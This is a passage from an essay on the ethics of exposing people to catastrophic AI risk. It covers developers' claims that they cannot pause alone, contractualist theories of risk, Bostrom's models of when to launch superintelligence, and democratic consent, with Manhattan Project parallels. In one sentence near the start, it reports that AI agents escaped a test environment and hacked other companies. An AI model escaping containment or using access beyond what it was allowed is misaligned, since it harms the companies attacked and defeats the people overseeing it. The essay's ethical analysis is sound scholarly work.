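### Whether a safer course is open

The rule also requires that no less harmful course would do, and developers often say that they cannot stop alone. In Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Stuart Russell reports that some chief executives have said this in public and others have told him so privately. The obstacle he describes is that investors would fire them, but that is a tiny harm compared with a chance of human extinction. It affects the weighing of harms only if the replacement would be more reckless, which is the argument from a less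 careful rival applied to a successor in the same company.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. This pressure explains why companies keep going, but not that they have to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training that summer after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. On 12 September, the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Although endorsing a slowdown is not agreeing to one, it makes it harder for any of the four to defend its speed by pointing to the other three.

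Anthropic prefers a joint pause. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. Verifying that others had paused would be difficult, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The law may also be an obstacle. A Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about antitrust rules, which legislators could fix, discourages the companies from working together on safety.

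Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a course between a joint pause and no pause, in which one company stops its research on new capabilities, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy but writes in a personal capacity, objects to lone pauses in general in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity.

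This is a serious objection to an indefinite pause. It has less force against Irving's proposal, because the company would lose only the time it spent paused. Karnofsky's point about timing is harder to answer. He thinks a lone pause would probably look like crying wolf while the evidence of danger is still ambiguous. But he grants that a lone pause could become the best option later, so a company that justifies its work by necessity has to keep reconsidering whether to pause.

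### Who is able to judge

Each developer knows its own models best but has a large stake in how their risks are assessed. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with rivals, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must also approve the assessment. The policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if the assessment covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI notes that the reports still rest largely on what the company says about itself.

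Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, and Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he expects the new policy to make honesty easier because an unwelcome finding no longer has such drastic consequences. That is plausible, but the new policy also allows the company to report a high risk and carry on.

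Anthropic's policy says what should happen if the necessity ends. If the company has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay further work until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Such evidence would be its equivalent of learning that the Germans had given up. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition applies, and there may always be another rival. Its founders left one rival, OpenAI, in 2020. By 2025 Amodei was also worried about the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he found it hard to imagine the United States and China slowing down significantly.

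A regulator that could inspect several developers could compare them better than any one developer could. It would still need to be independent of a government that was trying to win the race. Most of the people exposed see only what the companies choose to publish, which is not enough to tell whether a new entrant has halved their risk or added to it.

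## The view that each exposed person must have reason to accept the risk

Contractualism is a family of moral theories on which an act has to be justifiable to each person it affects. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to save five others fails this requirement, because the surgeon can tell that patient only that five is more than one. In the best-known version of contractualism, from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. A risk is therefore permissible if no exposed person could reasonably reject the rule that allows it.

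Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the test with a choice between killing one man, Bob, and letting ten million people feel slight discomfort. Each objection has to belong to a single person, so the ten million cannot add theirs together. The test therefore compares Bob's objection to dying with one person's objection to slight discomfort. It would be unreasonable to reject a rule that burdens you when every alternative would burden someone else much more, so none of the ten million could reasonably reject a rule that spares Bob.

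Contractualists do not actually ask Bob, however. They consider the reasons that people in his position normally have, such as an interest in staying alive. Their view is therefore a demanding form of hypothetical consent. It gives every exposed person a veto but counts only reasonable vetoes, so nobody can block a life-saving project out of spite. This means that someone other than the exposed person must decide which refusals are reasonable.

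Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, observes that contractualism seems well placed to explain why a person can reasonably accept the risk of a harm that nobody could acceptably inflict on her directly, though he finds it hard to say what "directly" means. A pedestrian can reasonably accept a small chance that a car will kill her, but she can't reasonably accept being murdered. Contractualists disagree about how strongly a person can object to a mere chance of harm.

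### Complaints before and after the outcome

Suppose a city of a million people can repair its roads with a quick method that spares everyone a year of traffic jams but will seriously injure about a hundred residents. Nobody knows who will be injured, so each resident's risk is about one in 10,000.

On the ex ante version of contractualism, the strength of a complaint depends on the chance of harm before anyone knows the outcome. A one-in-10,000 risk of ending up in hospital is arguably a smaller burden than a year of traffic jams, so nobody could reasonably reject the quick method. On the ex post version, the strength of a complaint depends on the harm people suffer once the outcome is known. A hundred people will end up in hospital, and each of them can object that this is far worse than sitting in traffic, so the city must use the slow method.

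The city can apply the ex post version before it starts work, because it already knows that somebody will get hurt. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. He says this condition is met when each of *n* people faces a risk of about one in *n*. That is a little generous, because if those risks are independent, the chance that somebody is harmed is only about 63 per cent. In the road case, the chance is almost 100 per cent.

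James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, argues that counting ex post complaints makes it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates. But James also finds it unclear how contractualism would differ from adding up costs and benefits, the method it was supposed to replace, if only ex ante complaints counted. For example, when every resident faces the same odds, a repair method that is a good bet for each of them is also a good bet in total. James nevertheless prefers the ex ante version, as do the philosophers Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar.

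Ex ante contractualism differs from the expected-benefit rule when the risk is concentrated on a few people. For example, the quick method might release a dust that harms only people with a rare lung disease, and the city might have a list of the hundred residents who have it. Each of them would then face near-certain injury and could reasonably reject the method, although the traffic jams would be just as long and the number of injuries would be the same. If the city lost the list, each of them could again object only to a one-in-10,000 risk.

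The ex ante version implies that known victims take priority over unknown ones, which is hard to accept. Frick defends this implication, but Korbinian Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), finds it troubling and thinks Frick's argument for it is unsound. Rüger recommends an amended ex post version instead. The ex ante version also seems to reward ignorance, because a government that never studied where the fallout from a bomb test would land could keep each person's complaint small.

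*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third version, which discounts complaints by objective risk, roughly the chance that really exists in the world, and ignores uncertainty that comes only from lack of information. This helps with the lost list, since the hundred residents had the disease all along. But it has the strange result that nobody had a complaint about atmospheric ignition, because the laws of physics presumably settled whether a bomb could ignite the air, so the objective risk was zero. The physicists who worried about ignition in 1942 could not have known the risk was zero, and they still had to decide what to do.

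### What the injured are owed

Endörfer borrows Kumar's case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Ten million people are in Jeb's position. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of being hit by aircraft debris, so about ten will be hit, including Jeb, who loses an arm.

On the ex ante version, Jeb could not have rejected air travel, because giving up flying would burden a passenger more than a one-in-a-million risk burdened him. Kumar thinks a rule that permits flying should also require airlines to take due care and give anyone they injure a claim to compensation. Endörfer agrees that Jeb should get compensation but argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the lost arm. The airlines could promise that sum to each victim, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing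 afterwards. Both offers have the same expected value before the accident. If the airlines raise the advance payment to a dollar, a person who cares only about expected value will prefer it, and Jeb will lose his arm and receive only the dollar, a result Endörfer calls callous.

People are usually willing to pay something to avoid a large loss, so perhaps Jeb could reasonably insist on the $500,000. Endörfer answers that Jeb would prefer a certain payment if it were large enough, say $10,000. But paying $10,000 to ten million people costs $100 billion, whereas compensating ten victims costs $5 million. Endörfer says the difference may hardly matter if enough people share the bill. Even with a hundred million passengers, though, each would pay $1,000 instead of five cents, and could reasonably object. Endörfer's argument is stronger when a dollar or two would satisfy most people, which is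 quite likely for such a remote risk.

A defender of the ex ante version could also say that Jeb, like any injured person, has a claim to ordinary help. Endörfer replies that if the duty to help is worth as much as full compensation, ex post contractualists can rely on it too and permit air travel, so the ex ante version loses its main advantage. If the duty covers only a bandage and a drive to the hospital, Endörfer argues, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be.

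The dollar is particularly hard to defend because Jeb never chose it. If he had turned down insurance and kept the premium, one might say that he had taken his chance. Here the choice was made for him on the basis of a theory.

Endörfer prefers the ex post version, which compensation makes less strict. If full payment restores Jeb to where he would have been, the heaviest remaining burden would fall on people who had to give up flying, so the flights may go ahead. But compensation cannot justify everything, such as deliberately shooting a stranger in the legs and then paying the medical bills. Contractualists of both kinds can say that people have reasons to reject such treatment apart from the injuries, for instance because it threatens their autonomy.

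Nor can anyone compensate a person who has died. Endörfer's ex post version therefore forbids a practice that will foreseeably kill somebody if stopping it would only inconvenience others. He allows an exception where stopping the practice would lead to more deaths. Ambulances may speed if they are expected to kill one pedestrian but save two patients. He accepts that the view is demanding, and suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over homes unless the airlines can compensate the people below. By the same reasoning, if a bomb test would foreseeably kill some downwinders, a government could not justify it by planning payments to their families like those the United States eventually made. It would have to show that cancelling the test would lead to more deaths.

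### Risks in exchange for risks

On the ex ante version, Jeb's only reason to accept air travel is that other people would lose more without it. Some writers think he should benefit from the arrangement himself. Hansson excuses driving because drivers endanger one another. More generally, he thinks people may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The risks exchanged need not be of the same kind, so Jeb might accept the risk from his neighbours' aeroplanes in return for their accepting the risk from his unlit buggy on the highway.

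In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher used a similar idea to decide who should pay for accidents. He argued that victims should recover damages for injuries caused by nonreciprocal risks, which are greater than and different in kind from the risks the victims impose in return. Two pilots flying near each other impose similar risks on each other, so after a collision neither owes the other damages unless one was at fault. A pilot who crashes into a house owes damages to the people inside, even if he flew carefully.

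Fletcher's test determines who pays, while Hansson's determines whether the exposure is permissible at all. Fallout from nuclear testing does badly by both standards, because Utah's sheep farmers imposed no comparable risk in return. Nuclear weapons may have protected the farmers too, as the government could argue, but the system was hardly fair, because people in Los Angeles got the same protection and far less of the fallout.

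Most people exposed to catastrophic AI risk impose no comparable danger on the companies that create it, so a fair exchange would have to come from the benefits of AI. These benefits could be very large, and unlike the convenience of air travel, they might reach nearly everyone.

### When everyone's fate is linked

Catastrophic AI risk also differs from falling debris in that a single event could kill everyone. The laboratory machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on earth. An imaginary food additive that gave each of them a separate one-in-a-million chance of death would carry the same risk for each person and the same expected number of deaths, about 8,000. The additive would almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people, whereas the machine would almost certainly kill nobody but could kill everyone.

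These cases are alike on the ex ante version, because each person's complaint is a one-in-a-million risk of death. A benefit large enough to justify the additive therefore also justifies the machine.

The ex post version treats the additive and the machine very differently. Thousands of people will foreseeably die from the additive, and each has a complaint at full strength, so ex post contractualists must forbid it unless a ban would cause more deaths. The machine will probably kill nobody, although, unlike the additive, it could end human history. Since no death from the machine is foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, he would let ex post contractualists discount the complaints against it, although they disagree about how. They may therefore have to forbid the additive and permit the machine.

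Most people would probably be more afraid of the machine. Contractualism has trouble explaining why, because it counts only the objections of individuals, and each person's own death is the same loss in either case. But a person can also have a stake in other people's survival. A woman dying from the additive can expect her children and her town to outlive her. If the machine kills her, nobody she knows will survive and nobody will finish anything she started. A contractualist can add this loss to her complaint, but it is harder to see how people who will never be born could have a complaint.

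Contractualists also judge general rules rather than single acts, which counts against the machine. If a rule let anyone run an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and people ran a thousand of them a year, the chance that one would kill everyone within a century would be almost 10 per cent. The ex post version would treat the catastrophe as foreseeable only over a period of about three thousand years, when the chance would reach 95 per cent.

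If a single project exposes each person to a 10 per cent risk of death, this reasoning about repetition is unnecessary, because the burden on each person is heavy even after discounting. Both the ex ante and ex post versions require that each person receive a benefit worth that risk. Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence could provide such a benefit.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects Yampolskiy and Russell's comparison with Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down goes on living, whereas everyone alive today will die unless medicine improves enormously. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. The patient might die during surgery, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps accumulating. He thinks a superintelligence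 that worked as intended could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. If it is built, he supposes that people would die at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

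Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it then gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 when 1 − *x* is greater than 40/1,400, or about 0.029, so building superintelligence lengthens the average life as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for example because ageing proved hard to reverse, (1 − *x*) × 60 would have to exceed 40, and the limit would fall to about 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be about 67 per cent.

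Bostrom does not recommend a 97 per cent gamble, and his later models allow people to wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in the model is after a little over nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would by then remove only about two percentage points of risk, while about 2.5 per cent of the population would die of ordinary causes, most of whom would have lived to benefit from a launch. Anyone who thinks a 19 per cent chance of killing everybody is outrageous will not find this version much more reassuring than the simple one.

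The models' results also depend on how people value distant years. If research makes no progress and all years count equally, the best policy is to launch immediately even at a 95 per cent risk. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year and the risk is 50 per cent or more, the best policy is never to launch. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although this bet breaks even in the simple model. He therefore tries a formula in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. Applying his middle setting to plain years of life lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to about 93 per cent for the 1,400-year life, and from 33 to about 26 per cent for the 20-year gain.

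### Whose operation it is

Hardly anyone has exactly the average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence adds 20 years to the life of someone who would otherwise live *L* more years, that person gains in expectation when *x* is below 20/(*L* + 20). The limits for three people show how much this threshold depends on age.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest worthwhile risk if it adds 20 years | Highest worthwhile risk if it gives 1,400 years in all |
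|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 99.6% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 70 | 22% | 95% |

If people stood to gain 1,400 extra years of life, nearly everyone would have a selfish reason to accept an enormous risk of death. If they stood to gain 20, a 30 per cent risk would be a very good bet for an old woman with five years left but a bad one for a child with 70, so no single level of acceptable risk would suit both.

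Bostrom says that the best launch time differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He points out that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social policy do, favours moving faster. Concern for family may change these preferences, since an old woman may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they want to hurry for hers, but Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

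Contractualists would compare the strongest complaint on each side. At a 30 per cent risk, the woman with five years left can expect 0.7 × 25, or 17.5 years, from a launch, so she loses 12.5 under a ban. The child can expect 0.7 × 90, or 63 years, from a launch, which is seven fewer than under a ban. If expected years are all that matters, the woman has the stronger complaint, and the child cannot reasonably reject the launch even though it is against the child's interests. The child has the stronger complaint only when the risk exceeds about 35 per cent. Hansson's test would protect the child at any risk above 22 per cent, because a system that shortens the child's expected life does not work to the child's advantage.

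One might reply that the woman has already had a full life and the child has not. Bostrom rejects the view that living much beyond 70 adds little. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. His answer is fair if superintelligence restores the woman's youth, but less so if it only gives her another 20 years of old age.

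In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a footnote that bears on linked fates allows *x* to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. A technology would then pass the simple test if it was certain to kill 96 people in every 100, chosen by a fair lottery, and gave the other four 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would let a government impose that. It passes because the model is based only on each person's prospects beforehand, as ex ante contractualism is.

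### What the patient wants

Haggstrom, who had complained that Bostrom left out consent, also objects that the model counts only people alive now, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the vast number of people who might live in the future. He adds that it measures how long and how well people live rather than what they care about, which for him includes future generations. He suspects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would not even say 1 per cent and would find the question absurd.

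That is a guess, and people's first reactions to a strange question may not be their considered views. Bostrom notes that people can misunderstand their own interests. Haggstrom anticipates this reply and calls it a kind of paternalism, though he objects only to the kind that offers people very long lives at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone. He would accept the consent of a solid majority of the world's population rather than demand unanimity.

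Bostrom answered similar objections in the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He also agreed that people may want the world not to end, but said this belonged in a different analysis, which he left for possible future work.

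Leaving some considerations out of a model is a reasonable way to do philosophy, since a model that included everything would be hard to learn from. But it fits less well with the paper's opening sentence, where Bostrom says without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery and not like Russian roulette. Someone who wants humanity to continue after her own death could accept all of his arithmetic and still think roulette is the better comparison.

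Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and has a utilitarian planner make the decision. Bostrom disagreed, saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis of the odds can help her make it. He added that one can study the consequences of building AI without settling who ought to decide, and that the real decision will probably come from processes that are not "maximally legitimate".

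Bostrom's defence is sound, but it means that his argument cannot replace consent. Showing that surgery is in a patient's interest does not show that she has agreed to it. Even a heart surgeon who is right about the odds may not operate on a conscious, competent adult without her consent. Most of the people exposed to catastrophic AI risk are also able to give or refuse consent.

The people exposed to the risk of superintelligence would not all agree to accept it. A surgeon can operate on an old woman who wants the operation and leave a child alone, but nobody can launch a superintelligence only for the people who expect to gain from it. A launch will expose some people to a risk they would have refused, and a delay will mean that some people who wanted the launch die before it happens.

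## The view that a legitimate public decision can replace individual consent

When a group of people must either all run a risk or all avoid it, they may never agree, but they can still vote. Supporters of collective authorisation think a fair vote binds even those who lose, because each person was owed only a fair say in the decision.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reaches this view by elimination. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to lift, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, but Häggström says that Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives the release might endanger.

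Giving all eight billion people a veto would stop technical progress. Without a veto, the procedure is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", as Hansson puts it. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit engineering on this scale, but he still thinks AI companies need democratic consent from the public. He would want it even if nobody died, because he expects the companies' plans to transform every part of society and severely disrupt the labour market.

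He asks for election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who are well informed about it, but in August 2025 he saw neither.

### What a vote can settle

The Condorcet jury theorem gives some mathematical support to the demand for informed voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a central defence of democracy against Plato, who wanted experts to rule, rests on this theorem. Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether a machine is safe, and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The majority will then be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If all the voters rely on the same misleading press release, their judgements are not independent, and the majority is hardly more reliable than a single voter.

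The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a machine has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The question of whether a cure for ageing would be worth that chance may not have one. The better argument for voting on that question is that everyone's life is at stake and no one's values obviously count for more than anyone else's.

An election is also a clumsy way to ask for consent, because a voter who fears AI but likes the governing party's tax policy has only one vote to express both opinions. This is presumably why Häggström wants AI risk to dominate the campaign. Voters would also need to know the total risk they were approving, which would be much larger than the risk from one model. Häggström points out that a company that accepts a 2 per cent risk of extinction for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and its rivals would do the same.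 If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

### Bystanders in medical research

Medical researchers have had a similar argument about people who never joined a study. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who consent but might pass the infection to neighbours who did not. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, reports that American rules set no specific limit on the neighbours' risk and do not require anyone to ask them. The bioethicist Seema Shah, quoted in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, says that only scattered protections exist.

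Holly Fernandez Lynch, another bioethicist, has pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the moral equality of volunteers and neighbours. One remedy is to keep the risk to neighbours close to zero. A report on proposed Zika trials took this approach, on the ground that third parties generally cannot know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. The other remedy is to ask everyone for consent. One writer on genetically modified insects wanted it from anyone the insects' release might affect.

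Steel thinks the second remedy would make research impossible, since nearly every trial affects outsiders somehow, even if it only makes parking harder. His deeper objection is that vetoes can conflict. Suppose a man slightly endangers a pedestrian by driving to work, but staying at home slightly raises the chance that his floor will collapse onto the woman downstairs. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour cannot both have a veto.

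The same seems true of the child who would refuse the launch of a superintelligence and the old woman who would refuse a delay. But Steel would be the cause of death whether he hit the pedestrian or fell through the floor, whereas the old woman would die of old age. The vetoes conflict only if withholding a possible cure counts as imposing a risk.

Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that consent is less often necessary for bystanders than for research subjects, even when the risk is just as large. Researchers use their subjects, but not bystanders, as a means to whatever good the study will do, so they must normally get subjects' consent before exposing them to any substantial risk.

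A rough test of whether a project uses someone is whether it would have gone equally well without her. The bomb test in New Mexico would have gone at least as well if nobody had lived nearby, so the ranchers downwind were bystanders. Most people exposed to catastrophic AI risk are also bystanders, because no developer needs them to be in danger. Chatbot users are a mixed case. A company that studies their conversations to learn how its model behaves is using them as something like research subjects, although the risk of extinction plays no part in what it learns. Yampolskiy's description of the spread of chatbots as an experiment on eight billion people is therefore closer to the truth for users than for everyone else.

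Even if Walen is right, bystanders still have serious grounds for complaint. A rancher who dies of cancer loses as much as a volunteer who dies in a trial, and the volunteer at least knew about the danger. Walen's distinction helps explain why a project might go ahead without each bystander's permission, but somebody still has to judge whether the reason for endangering them is good enough.

In medicine, if anyone decides on behalf of people outside a study, it is often a review board. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, SACHRP, which advises the US health department on research ethics, says that boards should review risks to these outsiders only when the risks are greater than minimal. Boards would not routinely look at harms no worse than those of daily life, such as parking problems.

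The closest medical parallel to catastrophic AI risk is research that makes viruses more dangerous, because an accident could start a pandemic. *All research that might result in a pandemic must undergo external review* (2023) says that many such studies are legal in many countries, including the United States, without consent or outside review. A task force report from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the promise of scientific knowledge alone cannot justify risking other people's lives, and calls for reviewers to consider bystanders. A good review board could stop a reckless experiment, but its expert approval does not amount to collective authorisation if the public did not appoint the board and cannot overrule it.

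### Who belongs to the public

Steel thinks a community can decide what its members cannot decide alone. A single pedestrian may not forbid someone to drive past, but the community may regulate how people drive and how sturdy their floors must be. He argues that a democratic community already makes such decisions through law, so a researcher who follows the law has the community's permission. A public meeting may improve the quality of that permission but is not necessary for it.

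By this reasoning, a frontier developer that obeys American law already has America's permission and does not need the election Häggström wants. Steel's argument is convincing for ordinary clinical trials, which legislators and regulators have dealt with for decades. It is less convincing where they have barely considered the danger, because a legislature's failure to forbid something it has never discussed is weak evidence of approval. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) found that existing rules on AI dealt with matters such as privacy and consumer safety and did not address extinction.

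Steel has a good argument that a state can have legitimate authority over research even if it represents some groups badly. Every state does so, and if that were enough to cancel its authority over research, it would also cancel its authority over taxes, fire safety and noise, and no real government would be legitimate. He makes a narrow exception for a state that is transparently indifferent or abusive towards a particular community.

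Borders are a harder problem for Steel. Many writers on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, accept the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Steel sees no natural limit to who counts as affected. A French trial tested whether an antibiotic could prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. It mattered to gay men who had not enrolled, and also to everyone sexually active in France, because any resistant bacteria would spread. Taken literally, he says, the principle could cover nearly every living and future person in the case of medical research. He settles for democratic states because they are the broadest bodies whose authority people generally accept.

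That is a sensible answer for a trial whose effects fall mainly within France, but not for an AI system that might kill everyone. If Americans approved the risk in a perfectly fair referendum, they could authorise it only for themselves, about 4 per cent of the world's population, and would be imposing it on everyone else.

Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* describes a proposal that fits the global case better. The proposal's supporters once wanted informed consent for geoengineering, but came to think that a decision is legitimate if the institutions making it are legitimate, represent everyone affected, and respect those people's moral rights. No such institution governs AI. A treaty would come closer, but many of the governments signing it would not answer to their own people.

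Steel compares people under undemocratic governments to an unconscious patient with no relative to speak for her. Doctors may treat her if waiting would do harm and her values are unlikely to make much difference to the choice. He would therefore allow a study of heat-reflecting roofs in such a country, because almost everyone wants to avoid heat stress. But if researchers are unsure what a fair procedure would decide, he thinks their uncertainty counts strongly against going ahead. A gamble on superintelligence is one of these uncertain cases, because sensible people disagree sharply about whether to take it. Anyone who thinks delay would lead to millions of deaths can weigh those deaths against this uncertainty.

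International law could protect foreigners without giving them a vote. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty under the right to life to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, even though its probability is uncertain. If they are right, a government that doesn't regulate the risk its companies create breaches a duty to people abroad as well as at home. But a state could fulfil this duty without consulting people abroad, so fulfilling it would not mean they had consented to the risk.

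### Outvoted, too young or not yet born

Almost everyone accepts that a majority may vote for a speed limit that will predictably lead to some deaths, but hardly anyone thinks it may vote to kill a minority. The legitimacy of such a vote depends a lot on whether the voters share the danger. Suppose a country of ten million people votes to test a weapon beside a valley where 5,000 people live, and the test gives each of them a 1 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. About 50 of them will die. The valley's residents are only 0.05 per cent of the population, so the others can easily outvote them at no risk to themselves. If the country instead had to choose the site by a fair lottery after the vote, each person would face a one-in-200,000 risk of death when voting, so the majority would at least be risking their own lives too.

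Another remedy is to give more say to people who have more to lose, which would let the valley's residents defend themselves. This would make little difference to a vote on superintelligence, because everyone's life is at stake.

People who share a risk may still gain unequally from taking it. If superintelligence carried a 30 per cent risk of extinction and otherwise gave everyone 20 extra years of life, it would raise life expectancy for anyone with fewer than about 47 years left. In a rich country, that includes most of the electorate. It would lower life expectancy for nearly all children, who cannot vote. Parents might vote with their children in mind, but the procedure does not require them to.

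In medicine, parents can usually give permission for a child, but their permission does not fully explain why exposing the child to risk is acceptable. *Does benefit justify research with children?* treats this as part of the general problem of imposing risks without consent, which also arises in flood relief and the storage of radioactive waste. An electorate that decides for children therefore needs to show that the risk is defensible from the children's point of view, not just that a majority voted for it.

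People who do not yet exist cannot consent. Wong calls the requirement to ask them impossible. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that the debate about their consent, real or presumed, is confused and gives no reason to restrict changes to inherited genes. It would be clearer to ask what present people owe to those who come later. Legislators can take those obligations into account, but they cannot claim that future people authorised their decisions.

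Majority rule is also easier to accept when the losers can try again. A citizen who loses a vote on taxes can campaign to reverse it at the next election, but nobody could reverse a decision that led to extinction. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority, as many countries do before they change their constitutions. A higher threshold protects the minority more, but it also brings back something like a veto. Even if nine-tenths of the world had to agree, the vote could still override 800 million people.

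Wong separates whether a decision is legitimate from whether it is justified to the people it endangers. He allows that a legitimate institution can make an illegitimate decision, and that people put at risk by even a legitimate project may be owed a moral justification. Even if the vote in the imaginary country were fair, the 5,000 people in the valley could still ask why the test had to take place beside their homes.

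### Money for a secret weapon

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had the approval of an elected president, Franklin Roosevelt, and funding from Congress. It had cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 1945, but almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for, because the army hid it under broad headings in its budget.

By the spring of 1945, about a dozen of the 531 members of Congress had been told about the atomic bomb or had visited the plants where its uranium was processed. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb. Four senators were told that June. The leaders agreed to get the money approved without awkward questions. Some members complained anyway, and in the spring of 1945 five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge,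 Tennessee.

Harry Truman was not among them. As a senator he ran a committee that investigated waste in war contracts, and in June 1943 he asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson told him it was secret, and Truman dropped the matter. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

This was arguably a kind of authorisation. Voters in wartime expect their leaders to keep military secrets, and few people think Roosevelt should have held a public debate on where to land in France. Citizens can delegate decisions they cannot safely discuss. The members of Congress who knew about the bomb also came from both parties, so the project was not one party's private scheme.

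But Americans knew that their army would invade Europe and that many soldiers would die, even though the time and place of the landings were secret. They did not know that anyone was building an atomic bomb, so they could not have been approving it or its dangers when they re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944. Delegation also needs someone who can hold leaders to account, and the few members of Congress who might have done so had agreed to help keep the others quiet.

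The secret briefings do even less to justify the risk to people in New Mexico. Physicists at Los Alamos did not study the likely fallout from the test closely until 1945, so the leaders who heard about the bomb in 1944 can hardly have weighed it. Their approval of spending on a weapon was not approval of a danger to particular families.

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the army released the government's official account of the bomb project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth. The account acknowledged that military security had prevented Congress and the people from debating the questions the bomb raised.

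### The Quebec Agreement

The governments behind the bomb did think consent mattered between themselves. On 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which restored cooperation between the American and British projects. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against third parties or sharing information about it with them.

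This gave Britain a veto on paper, and the Americans followed the procedure. On 4 July 1945, the British representative at a meeting in Washington gave his government's consent to the use of the bomb against Japan. Britain held a general election the next day, but the voters knew nothing about the decision and so could not reward or punish anyone for it.

Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly committed their countries to the agreement without the approval of either legislature. Roosevelt never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, and leading members of Congress learned of its terms only in 1947. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. Churchill did not read the text to Parliament until 1954.

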